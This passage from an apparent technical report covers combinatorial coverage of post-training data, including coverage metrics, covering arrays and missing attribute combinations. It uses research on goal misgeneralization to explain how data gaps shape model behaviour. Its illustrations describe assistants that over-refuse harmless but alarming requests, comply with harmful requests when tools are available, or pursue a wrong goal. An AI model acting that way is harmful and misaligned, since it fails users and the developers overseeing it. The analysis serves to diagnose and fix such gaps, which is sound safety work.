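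These measures fit into existing safety practice. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka note that ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars, highly recommends deriving tests from equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that a system should handle alike. Rainy, curvy tarmac roads could be one class. The k-projection measure keeps the number of classes manageable by requiring only that every pair or triple of conditions be covered. A later standard, ISO 21448 (2022), deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system misreading a scene. Developers who follow it should reduce the risk from both known and unknown scenarios. Coverage of listed conditions helps with the known scenarios, but an unknown scenario may involve an attribute that nobody listed, as in the labelling problem at the end of the previous section.

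### Listing the most general gaps

A developer who wants to fix the data needs a list of gaps rather than a percentage. The small dataset lacks 10 pairs and 14 triples, but listing all 24 would be repetitive because a triple must be missing if any pair within it is missing. For example, if no weapons request has a tool call, then no weapons request in Swahili has one.

Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, remove this repetition. They define a pattern as a choice of levels for some attributes, with the other attributes left open. A pattern is uncovered if it has fewer examples than a stated minimum. It is a maximal uncovered pattern if it is uncovered but reaches the minimum as soon as any one of its attributes is left open. With a minimum of one example, the small dataset has ten:

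- weapons with tool call, with code, and with Swahili
- medicine with tool call, with code, and with English
- cooking with chat and with Swahili
- Swahili with tool call and with code

All 14 missing triples contain at least one of these pairs, so none of them appears on the list.

This method also distinguishes a missing level from a missing combination, so a short list can mean that the gaps are large. Without the medicine example, the data would contain no medicine or Swahili. The number of missing pairs would rise from 10 to 13, but the list would shrink to five entries: medicine, Swahili, weapons with tool call, weapons with code, and cooking with chat.

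Adding an example can also reveal gaps in larger combinations. Adding a weapons request with a tool call in Swahili would remove three pairs from the list and add two triples. One of these triples is a weapons request with a tool call in English. The data would then contain an example of each of its pairs, but none of the full combination.

Asudeh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee to list all maximal uncovered patterns in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the data. The reason is that the list itself can be exponentially long. Take an even number $n$ of examples with $n$ yes/no attributes, where the first example has "yes" only for the first attribute, the second only for the second, and so on. Set the minimum at $n/2 + 1$ examples. Now choose any half of the attributes and require "no" for all of them. The examples that match are the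 $n/2$ whose single "yes" lies elsewhere, which is one too few. Dropping any one of the requirements lets in one more example and reaches the minimum, so the pattern is maximal. Every way of choosing half the attributes gives another such pattern, and there are

$$\binom{n}{n/2}$$

ways. Twenty examples produce 184,756 of these patterns, and forty produce about 138 billion. Even a perfect algorithm would need that long just to write them down.

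The problem is usually more manageable in real data. Asudeh and colleagues took 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes, required at least 50 listings per pattern, and found several thousand maximal uncovered patterns. Only one was a single level, and fewer than forty were pairs. Their algorithms save time by skipping every pattern that adds levels to a known gap. A developer who needs only the missing pairs can count pairs directly.

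### Why large datasets look complete

If there are $n$ attributes with $v$ levels each, the number of t-way combinations is

$$\binom{n}{t} v^t$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose the attributes, and the second counts the ways to set their levels. Twenty attributes with five levels each give 4,750 pairs and 142,500 triples. The last column below shows how many examples each combination would have if a million conversations were spread evenly.

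| Levels combined | Possible combinations | Average examples per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 8,000 |
| 4 | about 3 million | 1,600 |
| 6 | about 606 million | 64 |
| 9 | about 328 billion | 0.5 |

At nine levels, almost half of the combinations must be empty however carefully someone collects the data, so reporting the empty ones as gaps would be pointless. Pairs have the opposite problem, because even a poor dataset of this size is likely to contain nearly all of them.

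Ten yes/no attributes make 180 pairs of values, but six well-chosen examples can cover them all. Dwyer and Stevens (2022) describe the construction in *Covering arrays*, part of the documentation for the mathematics software SageMath. Every attribute is "no" in the first example and "yes" in exactly three of the other five. There are ten ways to choose three examples out of five, so each attribute can have a different set.

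This works because any two attributes show all four combinations. Both have "no" in the first example. Each has "yes" in three of the other five examples, so their sets of three must overlap, and both have "yes" somewhere. Because the sets differ but have the same size, each attribute also has "yes" in some example where the other has "no". By the same formula, 20 examples can cover every pair among 92,378 yes/no attributes. Covering triples takes more examples, but not many more. The mathematician Colbourn gives a 13-row array that covers all 960 three-way combinations of ten yes/no attributes.

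Nobody chooses post-training data this way, but a million conversations can cover every pair of attributes by accident. If two attributes each occur independently in 1 percent of conversations, they will occur together in about 100 of them. Labelling errors will also make some missing pairs look present. A developer who reports that a million conversations cover every pair has therefore shown very little. It is more useful to report how many examples each pair has and whether that number is surprisingly low.

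### Minimum counts and expected counts

In ordinary software, one test containing the combination of inputs that triggers a fault is usually enough to reveal it. But models learn through repetition, so one appearance of a combination in training may not be enough to influence behavior, as Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue. The obvious remedy is to require a minimum number of examples of each combination, but it's hard to say what the minimum should be.

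Asudeh and colleagues borrow a figure of about 30 from statistical sampling and compare it with the results of a small experiment. They used COMPAS, a set of 6,889 criminal records that the news organization ProPublica collected while investigating racial bias in risk scores. They trained a decision tree, which classifies people through a series of simple questions, to predict from sex, age, race and marital status whether someone had reoffended. In one version, they removed every Hispanic woman from the training data but kept Hispanic men and other women, so only the combination was missing.

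The tree was right for fewer than half of the 20 Hispanic women in the test, compared with 76 percent of people overall. Accuracy for Hispanic women improved as Asudeh and colleagues added them back to the training data 20 at a time, with gains slowing at around 40. Overall accuracy stayed at 76 percent throughout, so a developer who checked only the average would have missed the problem. Accuracy also varied among other groups when each was left out of training, at 39 percent for women in the "other races" category and 59 percent for men in that category.

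This small experiment directly shows that a missing pair can matter, but it only weakly supports a minimum of 30 or 40. The test included 20 people, so each person changes the accuracy by 5 percentage points. A decision tree also learns only from its training table, whereas a language model has already learned a great deal before post-training. In the robot experiment described earlier, one demonstration per task was enough for a large improvement. It would be sensible to report gaps at several minimums and check whether the predictions change.

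In a pilot study of several classical learning algorithms on one dataset, Lanus, Lee and colleagues found that uneven counts of combinations could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data might not undo the effect. They also found that a feature's importance to the model did not predict how much the unevenness affected performance.

A fixed minimum also treats common and rare attributes alike. The alternative is to compare the number of examples with the number that would occur by chance if the attributes were independent:

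$$E = n \cdot p_a \cdot p_b$$

Here $n$ is the size of the dataset, and $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the shares of examples with levels $a$ and $b$. The previous section's estimate of 17,000 multi-turn math conversations in Tulu comes from this calculation.

Suppose that 5 percent of a million conversations contain harmful requests and 20 percent have tools available. If the two were independent, about 10,000 conversations would have both. If only 40 do, a rule requiring at least 30 examples would count the combination as covered, even though it appears 1/250 as often as expected. But if two topics each occur in one conversation in 10,000, the expected number of conversations with both is 0.01, so finding none is unsurprising.

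The comparison needs a reasonably large expected count. If the attributes are independent and the expected count is $E$, the chance of finding no examples is roughly $e^{-E}$, which falls to 5 percent when $E$ is 3. In the dataset of four examples, cooking and chat each occur twice, so we would expect them to occur together once. Finding no such example would happen by chance about a third of the time, so it is almost no evidence that the attributes are dependent.

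A low ratio suggests that something in the collection process kept the attributes apart, as with the two separate batches of safety data in the report's opening example. But a combination that is absent by chance gives a model as little to learn from as one that is absent by design. Expected counts are therefore better for deciding which gaps to investigate first than for deciding what is a gap.

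Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) instead compare how often a combination occurs in one class of examples with how often it occurs in the rest, a method they call combination frequency differencing. They used it to find weaknesses in physically unclonable functions, which are circuits that give a chip something like a fingerprint. An analyst of post-training data could compare conversations where the assistant refused with those where it complied. If tools were available in none of the refusals and 40 percent of the others, the 40-percentage-point difference would reveal a spurious correlation like the one in the opening example.

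### Combinations that can't occur

Every coverage formula requires deciding which combinations are possible. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, in their prototype for driving images, removed the pairing of a one-lane road with a car in the second lane from the denominator because it cannot occur. Asudeh and colleagues ask an expert to write rules that exclude impossible combinations, and give pregnant men as an example.

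Suppose the developer in the small dataset example offers tool calls only in English. The count then excludes the pair of tool call and Swahili and the three triples that contain it. Two-way coverage rises from 11/21 to 11/20, and three-way coverage from 4/18 to 4/15, although the data have not improved.

Several rules together can make a combination impossible even when none of them mentions it. If voice calls are available only in Swahili and code requests only in English, no voice call can contain code. To find such cases, a program has to check whether any complete example could contain the pair without breaking a rule. Solvers can do this for each pair or triple in turn. Counting all the full combinations the rules allow is much harder.

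A rule can also exclude full combinations without excluding any pair of values. Qin and colleagues describe a software system with three operating systems, three browsers, two networks and two databases, in which Linux with Internet Explorer can't run on a local network. This rule removes 2 of the 36 full combinations, but all 37 pairs remain possible, so a check limited to pairs would not detect the rule.

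The more serious risk is excluding a combination that is merely unlikely. A developer might decide that nobody would ask for scam emails through a corporate email tool, and delete "harmful request, tools available" from the list. Coverage would go up, and the report would no longer include the gap that caused the failure in the opening example. A safer rule is to exclude only combinations that the product makes impossible, and to keep rare ones with a low weight.

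### Choosing what to add

One new example can fill several gaps. A developer who starts with no data can use a covering array, a set of examples in which every possible t-way combination appears at least once. In Qin and colleagues' software system, 9 of the 34 valid configurations are enough to cover all the pairs.

With existing data, the task is a hitting set problem, which means finding the smallest set of examples that fills every gap on a list. Asudeh and colleagues proved that their version of the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka proved that even deciding whether one new example can raise three-way coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, although single levels are easy. These results don't extend to every related problem. *A survey on the state of the art of complexity problems* (Kampel and Simos, 2019) corrects several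 false statements about NP-hardness in the literature on covering arrays.

In practice, a greedy method often does well enough. It picks the example that fills the most gaps, removes those gaps from the list, and repeats. The number of examples it chooses exceeds the minimum by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of gaps. On the small dataset it could choose:

| New example | Gaps filled |
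|---|---|
| weapons, tool call, Swahili | 3 |
| weapons, code, Swahili | 2 |
| medicine, tool call, English | 2 |
| cooking, chat, Swahili | 2 |
| medicine, code, English | 1 |

These five examples fill all ten gaps. Five is the minimum because five of the gaps are pairs of topic and format, and each example can fill only one of those.

Engineers working on automated driving use a solver to choose the next example. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) demonstrate this in *nn-dependability-kit* with six photos of a German motorway, labelled by weather, time of day, lane, bend and road surface. The photos cover 6 of 72 full combinations and 32 of 57 pairs of attribute values. For the next photo, the solver suggests a cloudy night with the car in the inner lane of a dry road that bends right. This would add seven pairs. An extra rule excludes sunshine at night. Audi used a proprietary version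 of the toolkit to improve a component for automated highway driving.

An engineer can take the suggested photo or simulate it. For conversations, someone also has to decide what the assistant should do. The solver can specify this only if the assistant's answer is also described by attributes. The methods above are also designed to keep the number of examples small, which treats all examples as equally hard to produce. A medical conversation in Swahili, for example, may need a specialist who speaks the language.

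When a large pool of unlabelled examples exists, developers can choose from it instead of writing new ones. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (Katragadda, Cody and colleagues, 2023) scores each candidate by which of its combinations are missing from the labelled data. Each missing combination of $t$ attribute values adds $1/t$ to the score, for $t$ up to six. A weapons request in English with a tool call contains one pair and one triple that the small dataset lacks, so it scores $1/2 + 1/3$, or about 0.83. The same request in Swahili contains three missing pairs and one missing triple, and scores about 1.83.

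Katragadda and colleagues tested this on six tabular datasets with three kinds of classifier. Their best method, which multiplied the score by the model's uncertainty about the candidate, came first in six comparisons. An existing method that picks examples on which several classifiers disagree came first in seven. Coverage was competitive, but their best method needs a trained model, which a developer who counts combinations before training does not have.

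The scores for the two weapons requests also show a weakness of choosing examples by how many gaps they fill. Both the greedy method and this score rank the Swahili version higher because it is unusual in more ways. But if the assistant refuses in that example, the model could learn to refuse weapons requests, Swahili requests, or only the combination. The English version fills fewer gaps, but the tool call is its only difference from a case the data already covers, the weapons request in English chat. It may therefore be the better example for a developer who wants refusals to carry over to tools.

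## Why a gap can leave behavior undetermined

A gap can cause a failure when the training examples fit several rules that disagree about the missing combination. Training still produces a model that follows one of these rules, and which one depends partly on factors that a count of combinations doesn't record. Two small calculations show this, one for demonstrations and one for comparisons.

### Demonstrations with two attributes that always coincide

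Suppose a developer describes each request by two numbers, $u$ for how alarming the wording is and $v$ for how harmful the request is. The training data contain a calmly worded, harmless request at (0, 0), which the assistant answers, and an alarmingly worded, harmful one at (3, 1), which it refuses. They contain no harmless request in alarming language, such as a question about killing a computer process, and no harmful request in calm language.

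A standard way to separate two classes is to draw the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the line that stays as far as possible from the examples on both sides. Here it passes through the midpoint, (1.5, 0.5), at right angles to the line that joins the two examples:

$$3u + v = 5$$

The assistant refuses anything that scores above 5. It therefore refuses an alarming but harmless request at (3, 0), which scores 9, and answers a calm but harmful one at (0, 1), which scores 1. Its behavior on both unseen combinations follows $u$. With the same data and the same gaps, both results are wrong if the developer meant to teach the assistant about harm (one is an over-refusal and the other a missed refusal), but right if the developer cared about alarming language.

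The boundary follows $u$ only because $u$ has the larger range. If harm ran from 0 to 4 instead, the boundary would be $3u + 4v = 12.5$, and both unseen combinations would follow $v$. In a language model, the range corresponds to how strongly the model represents an attribute internally, which a developer can't determine from the labels.

The calculation has some bearing on real models, even though they are not two-number classifiers. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) studies models that learn only how to weigh a fixed set of features. For these models, gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the smallest weights that fit the examples, which for a yes/no label means the widest margin. Under certain conditions, such models also accurately describe the fine-tuning of neural networks.

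### Comparisons that never contrast the right thing

For comparisons, let $a$ be 1 if an answer refuses and 0 if it complies, and let $s$ be 1 if the prompt comes with tools. Among harmful requests, suppose the reward is

$$r = b \cdot a + c \cdot a \cdot s$$

so that $b$ is the value of refusing in chat and $c$ is how much that value changes when tools are available. Two answers to the same prompt share $s$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which is the formula given earlier for turning scores into preferences, only the difference in rewards matters:

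$$r(A) - r(B) = (a_A - a_B)(b + c \cdot s)$$

Suppose the data pairs refusals with compliant answers only in chat. In those pairs $s$ is 0, so $c$ disappears. In pairs with tools, both answers refuse or both comply, so the first bracket is 0 and $c$ also disappears. Every value of $c$ therefore fits the data equally well. If $b$ is 2, a refusal beats a compliant answer 88 percent of the time in chat. With tools, it does so 88 percent of the time if $c$ is 0, but only 12 percent if $c$ is −4.

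To find this gap, a developer can count the pairs whose answers differ in the attribute they care about. Counting prompts would not reveal it.

Liu and colleagues give a formula for how much a comparison reveals about a reward model. By this formula, a pair that contrasts a refusal with compliance when tools are present adds $p(1-p)$ to the information about $c$, where $p$ is the chance that the refusal wins. Other pairs add nothing, so even a million more comparisons in chat would not help. With $p$ at 88 percent and $b$ already known, 30 pairs with tools give an estimate of $c$ with a standard error of about 0.56. Refusals become more likely to lose than win only when $c$ falls below −2, so if the true value is 0, 30 pairs are enough to rule out a reversal. A real reward model has billions of parameters and might not learn so efficiently, but the calculation shows that a small amount of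 the right data may be enough to fill a gap.

The same thing can happen with more attributes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which an assistant learns a traveler's tastes from two past bookings. Both times she took the only non-stop flight. Her true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. Weights of +1, −5 and +2 explain her bookings just as well, because the dislike of stops is enough to explain both choices. An assistant that learns the second set books an expensive night flight, the worst one available.

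### What "coverage" means in preference-learning theory

Theorists who study preference data also use the word coverage, but for something else. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, write the condition as

$$\max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

$x$ is any prompt that occurs in the data, and $y$ is any possible answer. The numerator is the answer's probability under a trained model $\pi$, and the denominator is its probability under the reference model, which generated the answers that people compared. Global coverage means that the same finite $C$ works for every model that training could produce. In effect, the reference model must have a real chance of generating every possible answer.

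Song and colleagues proved that direct preference optimization (DPO) needs global coverage to guarantee a good result. In their counterexample, there are three answers, and the reference model writes only two of them. DPO training can match the true rewards of those two almost exactly and still give probability to the third, which nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only local coverage, which is global coverage restricted to models close to the reference. Its drift penalty, measured on fresh answers from the model being trained, keeps that model close to the reference.

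When Song and colleagues added such a penalty to direct preference optimization for a 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model, the model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4 to 50.5 percent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) uses the theorem to explain why reinforcement learning does better when preference data lack diversity. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) builds further guarantees on a form of local coverage.

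None of these results concerns missing attribute combinations. The condition applies only to prompts in the data, so a dataset could satisfy it without containing any harmful requests with tools. A dataset that contains every combination could also fail the condition if the reference model would never write some answer. Reinforcement learning generates fresh answers, but this doesn't fill the gap because the developer still chooses the prompts. Even if the prompts include harmful requests with tools, the reward model that scores the answers may have an arbitrary $c$.

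The two ideas are connected when answers share features. In another example from Song and colleagues, three answers have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the best answer is absent from the data. Suppose people compare only the first two and prefer the second. Training then shifts weight toward the second feature, so the third answer gains the most probability although it isn't in the data. The preferred answer can even become less likely. If the third answer is the best, the model has extrapolated correctly, but we can't confirm from the data that it is.

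### Three ways a gap gets filled

A model always does something when it meets a missing combination. It may compose correctly from the parts it has learned, apply the rule of an attribute that went along with the intended one in training, or fall back on the habits of the pretrained model. For the opening example of harmful requests with tools, these lead to different predictions:

| What fills the gap | Behavior in the empty box | What should change it |
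|---|---|---|
| Correct composition | refuses | removing related boxes, such as harmless chat |
| A correlated attribute | completes the task as competently as any other tool task | a modest share of refusals with tools |
| Pretrained habits | does what the model did before post-training | a different starting model |

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, worked out when correct composition is possible in principle. They studied classifiers that must recognize unseen combinations, such as a waterbird on land, and assumed that each attribute contributes its own separate term to the probability of an image. Under this assumption, three boxes out of four determine the last one. Translated to the opening example:

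$$\text{harmful, tools} = \text{harmful, chat} + \text{harmless, tools} - \text{harmless, chat}$$

They use the term "discrete affine hull" for the set of all combinations that such sums can reach, and they proved that no method can recover combinations outside it from the data alone.

This is a reason not to treat all gaps alike. In the previous section's dataset of four examples, weapons and medicine occur only in chat, while cooking occurs only with tool calls and code. No example pairs a topic from one group with a format from the other, so all five missing pairs of topic and format lie outside the hull. Adding any one of them, such as cooking in chat, would bring the other four inside. Coverage would rise only from 4/9 to 5/9, but the data would then determine behavior on all nine pairs, provided that topic and format contribute separately.

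Ordinary training may not take advantage of this. Mahajan and colleagues point out that a standard classifier gives zero probability to combinations missing from its training data, so they designed a different one. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that a model can partly memorize its training examples even when it extracts the correct rule, a problem they call memorization leak.

A simple model of the opening example gives each level a weight, scores refusal as +1 and compliance as −1, and uses the smallest weights that fit the three filled boxes. It gives the empty box a score of +1, a clear refusal. If each full combination also gets its own weight, those weights account for part of the training scores but contribute nothing in the empty box, where the score falls to 0.29. This still favors refusal, but other influences could easily change the outcome. If the harmless chat is also missing, the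 score is exactly 0, because the attributes then coincide perfectly, as in the example of alarming and harmful requests, and the data favor neither attribute.

Lippl and Stachenfeld proved that models with fixed features respond to a new combination by adding up values for the parts and smaller combinations they saw in training, provided the similarity between inputs depends only on how many parts they share. That supports counting pairs and triples, because a missing triple is less worrying when the model has learned values for all its pairs. But adding separate values for two attributes can't capture a rule that depends on whether they match, such as the rule that an assistant should usually answer in the user's language. Suppose the training data compares answers in different languages only on English prompts, where the English answer is preferred. A reward model that adds separate values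 for the prompt's language and the answer's language will then score English answers higher on Swahili prompts too.

The variety of the training data also affects whether models combine parts at all. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, trained image generators on restricted sets of combinations, such as discs with certain sizes, positions and amounts of red. The generators reproduced the combinations almost exactly when trained on 10 to 20 of them, but produced many new ones when trained on around 100. Making the network eight times larger or changing the number of images made almost no difference. These are older image generators, but the result fits the more recent image experiments described earlier, in which variety also helped more than repetition. A gap could therefore be more dangerous in a narrow dataset than in a varied one with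 the same percentage coverage.

If a model relies on a correlated attribute when a combination is missing from its training data, it should fail in a predictable way. An assistant that associates tools with compliance will competently send a scam email when asked to use its email tool. An assistant that associates alarming words with refusal should both refuse harmless requests that sound alarming and comply with harmful requests that don't, so an analyst who finds one kind of error should look for the other.

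The case for pretrained habits follows from the standard training objective, which rewards high scores and penalizes drift. In the ideal solution that Liu and colleagues give, post-training multiplies the starting model's odds by a factor that depends on the rewards:

$$\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(A) - r(B)}{\tau}\right)$$

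where $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model refuses 20 percent of harmful requests with tools, which is odds of 1 to 4. If the reward for refusing is higher by $3\tau$, the odds are multiplied by about 20 and refusals rise to 83 percent. If the reward model is indifferent in the gap, refusals stay at 20 percent. The starting model here has usually been through supervised fine-tuning, so its habits are a mixture of pretraining and demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues report evidence of such a return to pretrained behavior at Anthropic, which a later section examines.

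On this account, a gap matters only where the starting model already behaves badly. A developer can check for this before preference training by running the starting model on prompts from the missing combination. Two assistants with the same post-training data but different pretraining should also differ most in the gaps. If the main cause is instead correlated attributes in the post-training data, the two assistants should tend to make the same mistakes.

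### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known demonstration of a correlated attribute determining behavior where the training data has a gap comes from the video game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents (programs that learn to act by trial and error) can handle courses they have not seen. A character starts at the far left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

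In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 of these courses and then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The training reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward because training lacked the combination that would separate them, a coin somewhere other than the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal.

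They also tested which wrong goal the agent had learned. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of each course rather than moving right, so they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right, through the wall. However, the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. The parts that choose actions and estimate reward were trained on the same data, but they generalized differently where that data had a gap.

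An agent can easily collect a coin by accident, because the coin may lie on its path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, reports that a standard agent collected 59.13 percent of randomly placed coins, only slightly above the 55.50 percent for a baseline that measures accidental collection. Tests of language models on missing combinations need a similar baseline, because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason.

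A little variety in training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2 percent of training courses, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues later repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each course was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

In a maze, by contrast, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept using location as a guide until its reward could appear across quite a large area. In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Color and shape had coincided perfectly in training, like $u$ and $v$ in the first calculation. The agent usually followed color, choosing the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

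More recent experiments suggest that a few examples may not be enough. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of training mazes in which the intended goal and the wrong one called for different behavior. Standard training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 percent in two environments and about 1 percent in a third. They argue that this happens because standard training maximizes average reward. If these mazes make up 1 percent of the total, an agent that fails in all of them loses at most 1 percent of the maximum reward, and imperfect training may never correct such a small loss.

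This suggests setting a minimum share of examples for post-training data as well as a minimum number. In the previous section, the 40 harmful requests with tools passed a minimum of 30 but made up only 0.004 percent of the data. But the game agents learned from scratch, and a language model that has already learned about both harm and tools may need far fewer examples.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training methods that keep returning to the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In one of the environments that had needed 10 percent revealing mazes, these methods worked with 1 percent. They depended on finding revealing mazes to repeat, so when the training set contained none, a method succeeded only if it could create them by editing existing mazes. A combination that is missing entirely from the data therefore still needs a first example, either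 added by a person or generated by the training method.

Shah and colleagues extended the idea of goal misgeneralization beyond reinforcement learning. They gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknown variables. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model was supposed to ask for their values before answering. It handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, it still asked questions such as "What's 6?" before giving the answer. All three cases were missing from the examples, but only one caused a failure. The examples lacked some levels of a single attribute, the number of unknowns, rather than combinations of attributes. They were also in the prompt, not in training data, so this is indirect evidence about post-training.

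Shah and colleagues' closest example to post-training is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant that gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They suspected that its training data had contained few harmful questions, so that the rule "give an informative answer" fit nearly all of the data. But OpenAI had also told its labellers to put helpfulness first, and one of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the labellers had judged harmful questions inconsistently. Without a count of the comparisons that involved harmful questions, nobody could tell whether the cause was a gap in the data or bad labels.

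Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the concept of goal misgeneralization can't be used to predict whether a model will learn the intended rule or the wrong one, only to show that both are possible. Many of their examples were also designed to fail, so they provide little evidence of how often failures occur. Shah and colleagues suggested measuring the frequency directly by taking features that never vary in training, varying them one at a time in tests, and recording what fraction cause the wrong behavior.

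## Whether gaps predict errors in image recognition

Image recognition is the easiest field in which to test whether missing combinations predict errors, because every image has a right answer and researchers can produce any combination of shape, color and angle. The results apply to post-training only by analogy, but they include some of the most direct comparisons between missing combinations and errors.

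### Rotated digits

In a 2022 experiment, Cody and colleagues trained a small classifier on 9,000 upright handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. It classified 99 percent of new upright digits correctly. They then tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotations, from 15 to 90 degrees.

Cody and colleagues gave every image four attributes: the digit it shows, whether that digit has a closed loop (as 0, 6, 8 and 9 do), how dense the ink is, and its position on a map. They made the map with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds the image from them. They plotted the compressed images in two dimensions and divided the plot into 25 squares, so that images in the same square have similar compressed forms. The four attributes give each image six pairs of values, and an image counted as uncovered if at least one of its pairs never occurred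 among the upright digits.

| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, covered images | Accuracy, uncovered images | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

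At every angle, the classifier did worse on uncovered images. But few images were uncovered (161 of the 10,000 at 15 degrees), so most errors happened elsewhere. For a yes/no predictor, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + h - f}{2}$$

where $h$ is the share of errors that the predictor flags and $f$ is the share of correct answers that it flags. At 45 degrees, uncovered images account for about 25 percent of the errors and 7 percent of the correct answers, which gives 0.59. At the other angles the published accuracies imply values between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing. Gaps therefore predicted errors better than chance, but only slightly.

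The digit itself is one of the attributes, so a rotated 4 is uncovered if it lands in a square where no upright 4 landed. By then it may look more like another digit, and nobody could flag it during deployment without already knowing that it shows a 4. This matters less for a developer planning a post-training set, who knows how the model should respond to each kind of request. The loop attribute doesn't change which images are uncovered. The digit determines whether there is a loop, so any unseen pair that involves the loop comes with an unseen pair that involves the digit.

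Cody and colleagues also tried a looser rule, which counts every image in a square as uncovered if any image in that square is. At 45 degrees the difference in accuracy shrank from 31 percentage points to 16, and at 75 and 90 degrees accuracy was slightly higher on the images counted as uncovered than on the others. This is some evidence that the pairs add information beyond map position. They did not make the same comparison for the digit alone. A 0 looks like a 0 at almost any angle, so having many zeros among the covered images could raise accuracy on them for reasons unrelated to pairs.

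Comparing whole angles gives a less favorable result. The natural predictor is the share of test pairs absent from training, since these are the gaps the classifier is tested on. That share stayed between 5 and 10 percent while accuracy fell sharply. It was 7 percent at 15, 60 and 75 degrees, where accuracy was 95, 27 and 20 percent.

Accuracy instead tracked the share of training pairs absent from the test images. Those absences can't have caused the errors directly, because the classifier was trained on those pairs and never tested on them. The share probably reflects how much the rotated digits as a group differed from the upright ones. The angle of rotation would have ranked the six test sets just as well.

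Even this correlation vanished when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder attribute. Rotation never changes which digit an image shows and barely changes its density, so they had added this attribute to capture rotation. They could do so because they knew the images would be rotated. Developers of language models often don't know what will change between training and use, and if their attributes don't capture that change, they will find few relevant gaps.

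Adding data to fill the gaps had mixed effects. Cody and colleagues compared a classifier trained on digits at 15 degrees with one trained on digits at 0, 15 and 30 degrees, and tested both at 30, 45 and 60 degrees. The wider training set reduced the number of uncovered images from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000 and raised overall accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Even if all 1,105 newly covered images had gone from wrong to right, they would account for less than 4 of those points. The rest of the improvement came on images that were already covered. The second classifier had also trained on a third more images, including some at 30 degrees, one of the test angles.

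In another experiment, they fine-tuned the upright classifier on rotated images. Using only uncovered images did not improve its accuracy, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample made the results worse. Mixing in images chosen by the looser rule helped. Cody and colleagues suggest that the strictly uncovered images are edge cases, too scattered to teach a general rule. They measured average accuracy, so the fine-tuning may still have helped on images in the gaps.

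### Comparing correct and incorrect answers

Because the results depended so much on one attribute, a natural next step was to have an algorithm find useful attributes. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) did this with metric learning, which transforms data so that examples of the same class lie closer together and examples of different classes further apart. The paper used six tables of data, on subjects such as wine, rice grains and tumors, rather than images.

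For each classifier, they separated the test examples it got right from those it got wrong. They then calculated what share of the training combinations each group lacked, and took a large difference between the groups as a sign that coverage predicts errors. The best of three metric-learning methods increased this difference in 10 of 18 cases, compared with the original attributes. It did not change the difference significantly in five cases and reduced it in the other three, all on the rice data.

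The measure could produce these differences even if errors had nothing to do with gaps. A small group of examples contains fewer combinations than a large one, so it will lack more of the training combinations whatever its examples are like. On the tumor data, a classifier with 92 percent accuracy gets about 105 test examples right and 9 wrong. With ten attributes, those nine examples can contain at most 405 of the 1,125 possible pairs.

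The results are much as we would expect from this flaw. Cody and Freeman found larger differences for more accurate classifiers, whose errors form a smaller group. The difference was near zero only for a decision tree that classified yeast proteins with 48 percent accuracy, so it had almost as many right answers as wrong ones. Comparing equal numbers of right and wrong answers would remove the problem, and any test on a language model that rarely fails would need to do the same.

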